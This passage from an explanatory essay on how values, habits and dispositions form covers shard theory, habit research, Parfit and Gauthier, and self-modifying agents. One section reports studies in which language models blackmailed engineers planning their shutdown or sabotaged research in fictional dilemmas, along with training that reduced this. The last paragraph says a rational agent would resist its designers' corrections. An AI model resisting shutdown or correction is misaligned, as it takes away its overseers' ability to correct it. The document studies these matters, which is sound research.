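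The instrumentalist could instead say that her fixed goal is to live well. This is harder to refute, because making good films might be part of living well. But the goal gives her little guidance until she has worked out what a good life consists of, and Millgram introduced practical induction to explain how people do that.

### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of how such learning could produce values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees her friend smile, which activates the reward centre in her brain. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates a "shard", a learned influence on her decisions that similar situations activate. On this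 theory, her values are made of shards.

Pope and Turner also describe how a shard could start to use knowledge. A baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens a reflex to grab juice when she sees it. Later, when the juice is behind her, she happens to turn round, sees it and drinks it, and the reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing. After many repetitions, she turns round when she expects to find juice there. Eventually she learns to make simple plans, and her shards "bid" for particular plans.

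How much a shard bids depends on context. Suppose that in the kitchen, the baby's juice shard bids 3 for reaching for a cup and another shard bids 2 for crawling to her father, so she reaches for the cup. In the garden, nothing activates the juice shard, so it bids 0 while the other still bids 2, and she crawls to her father. Her choice can change in this way without her changing her mind about how good juice is.

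Pope and Turner explain values in terms of learned dispositions, which reverses the reduction that defenders of the belief–desire model hope for. Davidson, for example, could try to explain a disposition in terms of a pro attitude. The baby's first reflex isn't a goal, because it doesn't represent an outcome, but it becomes more like one as she learns to combine it with what she knows about where the juice is.

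In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning. But it neglects top-down influences, which in ErisApprentice's view may make what people learn less tied to particular situations. For instance, a woman who reads that forced labourers harvest the cocoa for her favourite chocolate may at once stop wanting it in any situation, even though she has never had a bad experience with it.

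### From heuristics to goals

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks shard theorists ignore the most interesting question, which is how simple heuristics combine into something that pursues goals. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he complains that shard theory mostly restates the assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Proponents of the theory had compared most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo would rather study a spectrum from heuristics to agents.

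Turner replies that shard theory was always about how intelligence develops out of interlocking heuristics. He also cites later work on a neural network that had learned to solve mazes in which the cheese was near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which suggests it had learned more than one tendency. But this doesn't explain how such tendencies become goals. Shard theorists describe simple reflexes at the start and shards that negotiate like small agents at the end, and Turner has agreed that a substantial gap lies between the two.

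Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) suggests one way goals could form. A person systematises her values when she comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo's clearest example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. She may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now lies whenever lying increases total welfare.

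Lindqvist could go through something similar. She calls whoever has waited longest, listens to relatives, and worries about patients who don't complain. One night it occurs to her that all of these habits protect people whom a busy department might overlook. If she makes protecting them her goal, she may start to make exceptions to the rules of thumb that the goal came from, such as calling whoever has waited longest.

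Ngo thinks people balance simplicity against keeping their existing values, and that they systematise their moral views much more than their taste in food. Values can also narrow, as when someone who wanted a successful career in general comes to care mostly about one ambition.

A commenter on Ngo's essay asks why anyone would adopt the broader value for its own sake. If Lindqvist already cares about three things, a goal that covers all three would be a useful shortcut, but she could keep checking it against them. Ngo answers that unsystematised values are often too vague to settle what to do when they conflict. That gives Lindqvist a reason to clarify her values, though not necessarily by finding one goal behind them. As another commenter points out, people can also resolve a conflict by adding an exception to a rule, and experts' rules tend to become more detailed this way. Learning can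 therefore produce more detailed heuristics instead of a broader goal. Ngo calls his account very speculative.

### Whether learners come to want the reward

If rewards shape what people want, people might also come to want the rewards themselves, which would give the instrumentalist a fixed goal after all. Ngo expects artificial agents to find this goal hard to learn, because reward is abstract and isn't closely related to what they observe. Turner adds that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain but care about many things besides those signals.

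Paul Christiano, who also works on AI, considers this weak evidence about learners in general, since evolution could have made people care about the outside world in other ways. Let R be the hypothesis that agents who learn from rewards usually come to care about reward, and O the hypothesis that they mostly care about other things. If E is the fact that people care about the outside world, then learning E multiplies the odds of O against R by

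P(E | O) / P(E | R).

If P(E | R) is 0.8, this ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, because no probability is greater than 1. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should raise her confidence in O from 50% to at most about 56%.

Turner suspects that P(E | R) is lower, because evolution could have produced people who want only the rewarding feelings that come from food, sex or raising children. If P(E | R) were 0.4, the ratio could be as high as 2.5. Vivek Hebbar asks whether such people would sacrifice themselves for their children. Turner admits that they probably wouldn't, which would create some selection pressure for parents who care about the children themselves.

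### What trained language models learn

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Researchers can train the same model in different ways, whereas they can't raise the same child twice on different experiences. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how different training affects this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models.

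Researchers gave one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of additional training. They then measured how often it chose to do harm in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of not doing harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
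| Similar examples, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test had surprisingly little effect by themselves. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice differed much more from the test, because the users faced the dilemmas and the model only had to talk about them, but it worked as well as the largest set of examples with far less text.

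The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in such audits. So a model can learn good behaviour that is largely confined to one kind of situation, as shard theorists might expect, or that carries over to very different ones. In a version of the sabotage test, the model did more harm when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, though the temptation was the same.

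The content of the advice mattered as well as its form. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to match the test.

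Good behaviour in many situations doesn't show that a model has a goal in the sense used here, because a disposition can operate across those situations without representing an outcome. Researchers would also have to check whether the model combines its supposed aim with new information, as Abel and Ho's marathon runner does.

Earlier reading can also change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read first. The examples alone can't explain that difference. Similarly, ErisApprentice suspects that local experience can't fully explain what people come to value.

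## Methods for changing one's own habits, attention and priorities

People can choose some of the experiences that shape them. Okafor might try to stop reaching for patients' wrists now that the monitors work, and Lindqvist might try to stop responding first to whoever complains loudest. Each would be using her existing goals to change a disposition that doesn't serve those goals.

### Habituation

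The first detailed account of how to change one's own habits is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle thought that people acquire intellectual virtues mostly from teaching, but virtues of character by repeatedly doing what a virtuous person would do. They become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. He also thought that repetition can't train a thing to act against its nature, so a stone won't learn to move upwards even if someone throws it into the air ten thousand times.

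Aristotle argued that a person can do the right thing before she is just, either by luck or because someone tells her to. A just person also knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. Aristotle treated pleasure as a sign of progress, so someone who gives up a luxury but resents doing so isn't yet temperate. He also advised people to find out what they tend toward and pull hard in the opposite direction, as one straightens warped wood.

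Habituation in this sense is broader than habit as psychologists usually define it, because it changes what a person enjoys and cares about as well as what she does without thinking. Most modern experiments study smaller changes.

### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a method that takes only a few minutes, in which a person decides in advance what she will do if a certain situation arises. Psychologists call this an implementation intention, or if-then plan. For example, Okafor might resolve, "If I reach for a patient's wrist, I will look at the monitor."

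Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, set strict conditions for an if-then plan. It needs a cue the person can perceive, an action she can take at once, and a clear link between the two. "I'll go for a run on Thursday at six" doesn't qualify, because she may see nothing at six that reminds her to run. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, psychologists think a good plan works by making the cue easier to notice and tying the action to it in memory.

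An if-then plan is a policy, but if the psychologists are right, it also works partly like a habit acquired by decision instead of practice.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of such plans and found a d of 0.65. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Most of the comparison groups had formed the same goal, so the goal alone doesn't explain the difference.

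Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer later combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them, and were highly motivated to reach the goal. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that the estimate of 0.43 for if-then plans relies heavily on laboratory studies in which researchers gave people a plan.

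The effects on everyday health behaviour are often smaller. Melum and Martiny-Huenger found 12 comparisons, with 2,399 adults, that tested strict if-then plans for eating more fruit and vegetables. People with plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than people encouraged to eat better without such a plan. At 80 grams a portion, that is about 23 grams, or a few grapes. All of these studies relied on self-reports, which probably matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review in which planning had effects of 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported health behaviour, but only 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour.

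Journals also tend to publish successful experiments. One analysis of healthy eating that Melum and Martiny-Huenger describe found an effect of 0.26, which fell to 0.12 after a correction for this. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31, or 0.18 without a few small studies with unusually large effects. But the average rose to 0.52 when the reviewers left out studies with a high risk of bias, so better studies don't always find smaller effects.

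If-then plans take only a few minutes to make, so even a small effect can justify making one. The link with motivation also suggests that they still depend on the goals they serve. If Okafor stopped caring whether she used the monitor, her plan would probably stop working, whereas a habit might continue.

### How long a new habit takes

Many people believe that a habit takes 21 days to form. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, trace this idea to the self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics* by Maxwell Maltz. The best-known measurement comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something healthy, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner, and to do it after the same daily cue for 84 days. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42. Lally and colleagues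 then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

y = a − b e^(−cx),

where y is the rating on day x, a is the level at which it stops rising, b is how far it has to rise, and c is how quickly it gets there.

Someone with the median value for each parameter (a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042) would start with a rating of 5 and gain about 18 points in the first three weeks, 7 in the next three and 3 in the three after that. She would reach 95% of her final level after about 68 days. Miller and colleagues' rule for habits without values produces a curve of the same shape, because each repetition closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

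The median time to form a habit was 66 days, but individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254. Those above 84 days are projections, since the experiment ended then. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. About half of the volunteers didn't repeat the behaviour consistently enough to form a habit, even though they had chosen it themselves. Missing a single day did little harm, lowering the next rating by an average of 0.29 points.

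Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of healthy habits, but only four measured how long a habit took to form. The medians were 59 and 66 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one of the four, people took an average of 106 days to form a morning stretching habit and 154 days to form an evening one. In another, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. Most of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias.

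Habit formation looks no more regular in more recent work. McAlpine, Liddelow and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation*, followed 41 Americans who tried to exercise more during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Their average habit strength rose from 2.8 to 3.3 on a 7-point scale (1 to 7) in 12 weeks, and neither a straight line nor a levelling-off curve fitted the group well. *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed* (Dienes, 2023) describes a plan by de Wit and colleagues for a larger test that may settle more, repeating the 2010 experiment with 800 people at four centres.

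Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, used records of what people did instead of questionnaires. The records covered more than 60,000 gym members and 5,200 health care workers at 30 hospitals, where sensors recorded whether the workers sanitised their hands on entering or leaving a patient's room, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit*. The gym habit took an average of about six months to form and the hand hygiene habit a few weeks, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*. Part of the difference may come from how often people get to practise, since a nurse passes through many doorways in one shift.

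The gym records are also relevant to whether habits persist when the reasons for them are lost. Gym-goers whose attendance was more predictable responded less to a programme designed to increase it. Buyalskaya and colleagues compare this to animals that keep working for a reward they no longer want. The comparison is loose because the programme gave people a new reason to go, rather than removing an old one as devaluation does. People who already went regularly may also have had less room to increase their attendance.

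Ratings of automaticity are even weaker evidence, because an action can become automatic while remaining flexible and tied to its original goal, as Lally and colleagues acknowledge. Their volunteers presumably still wanted to be healthy after 12 weeks, so nobody learned whether they would have kept eating fruit after losing that reason.

### Changing the situation

Breaking an old habit is a different problem from forming a new one. If a familiar setting triggers the habit, changing the setting may work better than resisting the habit each time. For example, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema didn't show that habit in a meeting room.

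*Pro-environmental habits* describes a more ambitious version of this idea, the habit discontinuity hypothesis, which holds that a big change such as moving house or starting a new job removes the cues for old habits and gives people a chance to form new ones. In a field study cited in CAST's *'Moments of Change' for Low-Carbon Behaviour* (2024), people who had moved within the last three months were more likely than others to adopt greener behaviour after researchers gave them help and encouragement.

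*Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* cites an analysis of 47 experiments in which people's intentions predicted their behaviour less well when the setting stayed the same. It also cites experiments in which people with strong travel habits asked for less information before choosing how to travel, even for an unfamiliar journey. Habits can therefore persist by keeping people from learning about alternatives.

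But moving house changes people's reasons as well as their cues. Someone whose new flat is next to a station has a better reason to take the train than before, so an instrumentalist would expect her to take it more often. A cleaner test would compare people whose travel options stayed equally good after the move. The British Department for Transport's review *Moments of change* also raises the question of whether results about moving house and travel discounts extend to other life changes and other kinds of help.

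A change of setting may leave the habit intact. A person who goes back to the cinema may start eating popcorn again, and Okafor might lose her habit on a ward where patients wear thick gloves but resume it when she returns. To replace the habit, she would have to practise something else in the old setting. *Maximizing benefits from evidence-based psychological treatments* argues that many therapies allow too little time for such practice. It gives the example of a course of 11 weekly sessions in which parents practised each new skill for only seven days.

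### Training attention

Anxious people tend to notice threats, and psychologists have tried to reduce anxiety by retraining attention. In *Combining Unguided Web-Based Attentional Bias Modification and Affective Working Memory Training* (2025), Nuijs, Larsen and colleagues tested this online with 433 anxious adults. In up to ten sessions, half repeatedly searched for the one smiling face among 15 angry, frightened or sad ones. The other half searched for a five-petaled flower among seven-petaled ones. Within each half, some also did a memory exercise with distracting faces, and the rest did an easier version.

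At the start, people took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer to find a smiling face among unhappy ones than to find an unhappy face among smiling ones. After training, those who had practised with faces found the smiling face more than a second faster than the unhappy one, while those who had searched for flowers were still slower to find the smiling face. The difference in bias between the two kinds of training was very large (d = 1.70).

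Anxiety fell in every group, and the training with faces made no significant difference to it. By the end of training, the largest average fall was about 5 points on a scale from 20 to 80, in the group that searched for flowers and did the easier memory exercise. Three months later, it was about 8 points, in the group that searched for flowers and did the full memory exercise. Anxiety also didn't fall further in people whose bias changed more (the correlation was 0.002). Only 41% of participants finished all ten sessions, which makes small benefits harder to detect, though the study did detect an effect on bias.

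The test of bias was very similar to the training, although half of the faces in the later tests were new. So people may have become good at finding smiling faces on a screen without changing what they notice at a party. Nuijs and colleagues also cite earlier reviews that disagree about whether such training reduces anxiety. *Social anxiety and attentional bias to negative emotional information* reports that bias and social anxiety fell in a group of students after ten days of training. But in the larger trial, anxiety also fell among people who searched for flowers, so a fall in a trained group does not by itself show that the training caused it.

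Results for other problems are no more encouraging. Bø, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of ABM on attentional networks and stress-induced emotional reactivity*, say that trials for depression have mostly found minimal effects, perhaps because the sham training used for comparison also exercises attention. Similar programmes try to draw people's attention away from temptations such as alcohol or drugs. *Smartphone-Delivered Attentional Bias Modification Training for Mental Health* combined 11 samples of people with anxiety or substance-use problems and found that training reduced their attentional biases by only 0.17 standard deviations on average, though results varied widely between samples.

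These trials don't rule out that people can change what they notice. Okafor learned to see grey skin, probably over years of finding out which patients were seriously ill. Murdoch's mother-in-law changed how she saw one person by looking again with a reason to distrust her first impression. Both had richer experience to learn from than ten sessions of clicking on faces, though Camp is probably right that people have only partial control over what they notice.

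### Comparing the routes

Suppose Lindqvist reads good evidence that loud patients are no sicker than quiet ones. She may believe it by the end of the page, and that evening she can instantly adopt a policy of ignoring noise. But on her next shift she may still turn towards the man who is shouting, and it may take her months to stop.

The ranking she endorses could therefore change as soon as she decides on it, while the weight she actually gives to noise would change slowly, if at all. In the meantime, she can get the order right without changing what she notices, for example by scoring every patient from written notes before she enters the waiting room.

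The difference in speed supports the view that her tendency is neither a belief about who is sick nor a desire for a means of treating the sickest patients. Either of those should have changed when she accepted the evidence.

But slowness to change doesn't distinguish habits from desires in general. A man whose partner has left him may accept that she is never coming back and still want her back for years. A smoker can believe every warning on the packet and still crave a cigarette. Some beliefs are slow to change too, as when a mother can't accept clear proof that her son is a thief. If everything that persisted despite argument belonged to a separate layer, that layer would include many of people's deepest desires.

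A better way to tell them apart is to see how a disposition responds to new information while it lasts, as with Okafor and the patient whose arms were in plaster. If the smoker's usual shop is closed, his craving will lead him to look for another, whereas a habit of reaching for the packet on his desk won't. The craving therefore works like a goal, even though it may be as hard to get rid of as the habit.

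A person may keep a habit only because getting rid of it would take too much effort. Changing a habit can take months of practice and often fails. This makes it less plausible that people who are able to change their habits must want to keep the ones they have, as a defender of the belief–desire model could argue. The argument may work for habits that someone has considered and could easily drop. But being able to change a habit over time doesn't make it a goal, just as nobody would call a person's muscles one of her desires because they depend on what she has chosen to do in the past year.

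## Whether it is rational to give oneself dispositions that can work against one's goals

Okafor and Lindqvist would each like to lose a disposition that gets in the way of their goals. But it can make sense to acquire a disposition that will sometimes lead a person to act against their goals. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting acts are rational. If the value of a disposition could make these acts rational, the disposition would itself help justify them, and so wouldn't belong to a layer separate from goals and reasons.

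### Parfit's cases

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a robber who threatens to start shooting a man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

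The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down the number of the car, so the robber has little to gain by staying or by killing anyone. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because taking the drug was rational even though what the man does under its influence is not.

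Another of his characters, Kate, is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also leads her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If the rewards of her work give her 80 points of happiness and the collapses take away 20, she is left with 60. If she cared less about her books, she would never collapse, but her work would bore her and give her only 40. She would be happiest if she cared as much as she does and stopped in time, but people with desires like hers don't stop in time. So it is rational for her to keep the desire, even though whenever she overworks, she would be happier if she worked less.

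This assumes that happiness is what makes Kate's life go well. If getting what she most wants matters more, overworking may be good for her, since it improves her books. Parfit therefore adds a case that doesn't depend on this assumption. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, to be paid when they arrive. He never does what he thinks will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he got home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The other driver can tell that he wouldn't, and leaves him there for the night. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when he thinks doing so will be worse for him.

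### Theories that defeat their own aims

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if he would achieve the theory's aim less well by trying to achieve it. His main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person's rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. A thief who keeps getting caught doesn't count against this theory, because he is bad at following it. The man in the desert follows it correctly and is stranded because of his disposition.

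Parfit argues that this doesn't refute the theory. According to the theory, the man should aim for his life to go well, but it doesn't follow that he should be someone who never acts against his own interests. If a different disposition would make his life go better, the theory implies that he should acquire it if he can. If he keeps his old disposition instead and his life goes worse, that is no more an objection to the theory than a patient's death is an objection to a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate when the patient ignored it.

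One could object that a theory of rationality shouldn't require the impossible, and Kate can't both have the desires that are best for her and always act rationally. Parfit answers that the man with the safe can't avoid acting irrationally either. It would be irrational for him not to take the drug, and if he takes it, he will act irrationally afterwards. Any plausible theory has to allow for this. Kate can admit that her overwork is voluntary and irrational, and accept it because it results from a desire that makes her life better overall.

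### Gauthier's defence of the acts

The philosopher David Gauthier agrees that people should acquire dispositions like these, but he thinks that it is then rational to act on them. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts an example from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The payoffs here are invented:

| | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Each harvests alone | 4 | 4 |
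| Each helps the other | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second farmer helps | 8 | 2 |

One farmer's crops ripen before his neighbour's. He is about to retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, he won't return any help he gets, because he gets 8 if he doesn't return it and 6 if he does. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help him. They each end up with 4, when they could have had 6 by helping each other.

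Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating badly. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, including through what it allows one to do, such as sincerely assure a neighbour that one will return his help. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would have better consequences at the time. The farmer can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely requires intending to keep it. So he should give the assurance and later help his neighbour. Gauthier adds that a person should commit herself only if she expects to end up better off than she would have been without any commitment. The farmer meets this condition because he expects 6 with the commitment and 4 without it.

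### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for acting on it. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink.

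The million may be harder to win than it first looks. She knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will already have the million or have missed it, so drinking the toxin then will only make her ill. If she expects not to drink it, she doesn't intend to. Kavka thinks that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. She has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she may be unable to form the intention.

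Gauthier thinks that she can form the intention to drink the toxin, and that she should then drink it. He points out that it would be worth a million dollars to have someone tie her to a couch overnight and feed her the toxin through a tube, if that satisfied the billionaire. Deciding to drink it would be better still, because she would avoid the uncomfortable night. This shows that being able to form the intention would be useful. It is weaker evidence that drinking the toxin is rational, because if she isn't tied to the couch, she still has to decide whether to drink.

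### Parfit's reply

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tests Gauthier's view with a case about two people on a desert island. A man has enslaved a woman by threatening to blow them both up, and he always carries out his threats. She frees herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and he can see that she has changed. But one day he forgets that she has changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her new disposition, they will both die.

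Gauthier at one time accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, but he later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it:

1. **It is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it.** The woman did, so she should let the man kill them both over a coconut.
2. **It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.** Suppose that her disposition once saved her life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring it was still good for her overall, so this version also implies that she should refuse and die.
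3. **It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now makes one's life go better.** She can now hand over the coconut. But by the same principle, the farmer can refuse to help his neighbour, because once his own crops are in, being trustworthy only costs him.

The version that gives the right answer about the coconut therefore doesn't support keeping promises, which Gauthier wanted to defend. It also implies that the woman shouldn't drink the toxin, since her intention to drink it is of no further use to her once she has the money.

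Gauthier also argued, in a debate about nuclear deterrence, that people can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy may require only the disposition. Suppose the robber recognises the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to prove he has gone mad. If the man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, the burning protects nobody and is just a bad side effect of a state that was worth being in.

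The toxin case is harder to dismiss in this way because the woman has to intend to drink the toxin, whereas the man with the safe doesn't have to intend to burn anything. She may be unable to form that intention unless she believes that drinking the toxin would be rational, in which case the belief would be worth a million dollars to her. But a profitable belief can still be false. Parfit imagines, for example, a demon who rewards people for believing that no act is rational unless the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

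Parfit's argument is stronger. A disposition can be worth having without itself justifying the acts it leads to. The farmer may have other reasons to help. His neighbour has just spent a week working in his fields and is counting on him, which seems a good reason to return the favour whether or not being trustworthy benefits the farmer.

### Two levels of moral thinking

The same issue arises for consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever has the best outcome. In *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, Rocchè (2026) discusses Parfit's example of a mother who helps her own child when she could have done more good for a stranger. A consequentialist would say that she acts wrongly, but that it would also be wrong for her to lose the love she acts from, because the world is better with such love in it. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

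The philosopher R. M. Hare based a theory on a similar idea in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. He divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, such as not to lie. At the critical level, they work out which principles it would be best for people to have, and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything and has no biases, and so needs only critical thinking. Real people have limited time and information and are good at making excuses for themselves, so he thought they should mostly rely on their intuitive principles and save critical thinking for calmer moments.

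In a 1984 article on consequentialism and alienation, Peter Railton describes a married couple, Juan and Linda, who work in different cities and usually see each other every other week. When Linda seems low one week, Juan makes an extra trip. He could have given the fare to a charity to dig a well in a village suffering from drought, which might have done more good. Juan doesn't think about this, because he loves Linda and wants to be with her. But he would change how he lives if he came to believe that it was morally indefensible. Railton thinks that someone like this can be a consequentialist, because he can judge his life as a whole by its consequences without using them to make each decision.

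Bernard Williams objected that an agent can't keep the two levels separate in this way. To Juan, Linda's unhappiness is simply a reason to go, but at the critical level he has to regard his love as a disposition that is good because of its effects. Williams doubted that Juan could think of his love that way and still love her wholeheartedly. One could give the two levels to different people, so that a few know the theory and everyone else just has the useful dispositions. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. One could also give them to the same person at different times, as Hare does, but Juan still loves Linda when he reflects on his marriage in a calm moment.

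The objection is stronger against Hare than against Railton. Hare expects people to choose and revise their principles by critical thinking, so they must sometimes treat their deepest attachments as things they might replace. Railton's Juan only has to be someone who would reconsider if he saw that something was badly wrong. This disposition is much like Bratman's habits of not reconsidering plans, and many people who love someone probably meet this condition without ever thinking about it.

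### Following rules that one thinks are mistaken

Rocchè compares these theories with Raz's account of authority. Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if following its directives would help her act on her existing reasons more successfully than relying on her own judgement would. Its directives then give her exclusionary reasons, and she should usually follow the directives even when they are wrong.

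Suppose Okafor's own judgement about doses is right 90% of the time, and the hospital's protocol is right 95% of the time. If she follows the protocol except when she thinks it is mistaken, she will always give the dose she thinks is right, so she will be right only 90% of the time. To benefit from the protocol, she has to follow it in at least some cases where she disagrees with it.

Rocchè contrasts rules and authority with consequentialism. A consequentialist who lets people act from love and ordinary moral feelings replaces an unnatural way of deciding with a natural one, and most people won't notice that anything is missing. Rules and authority do the opposite, because they require people to put aside their own sense of what is right, and people can often see when a rule gives the wrong result. Rocchè suggests that this makes the rule of law mentally demanding, a hypothesis he doesn't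 test.

Rule-following also gives a partial answer to Williams. When Okafor measures out a dose that looks wrong to her, she is aware of both levels at once, which may be uncomfortable. But nurses do follow protocols in such cases. So a person can sometimes act on a disposition while seeing it as a mere means, although this may be easier with a protocol than with a marriage.

### Agents that change their own policy or utility function

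People change their dispositions slowly and with difficulty, but a computer program could change one by editing a line of its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent would want to do this. The agent can modify its policy, the rule that selects its next action given everything that has happened so far, or its utility function, which scores how good each course of events is. Changing the utility function also changes what the agent does, because it then pursues something different.

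To decide whether to modify itself, an agent has to predict the future and score it. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy will stay in charge.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function, and predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

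In simplified form, the realistic agent gives an action the value

Q = E[ u(next step) + γ × V(later steps under the new policy) ],

where E again means the expected value, u is the agent's present utility function, V is the value of what follows as judged by u, and γ, between 0 and 1, says how much later steps count.

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Suppose it has three games left, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and all games count equally. It now wins 60% of its games, but with the new function it would have no reason to play well and would win 10%.

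| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't foresee that it will play worse, so it could ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by that original function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had already argued that an agent of this kind won't change its utility function, but he assumed, as the later proof does not, that it modifies itself only when it expects a definite improvement.

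A realistic agent would also resist changes its designers want to make. If they gave it the wrong utility function by mistake, it would judge their correction by that function. And if they meant it to learn better goals over time, it would have a reason to stop itself from learning them.

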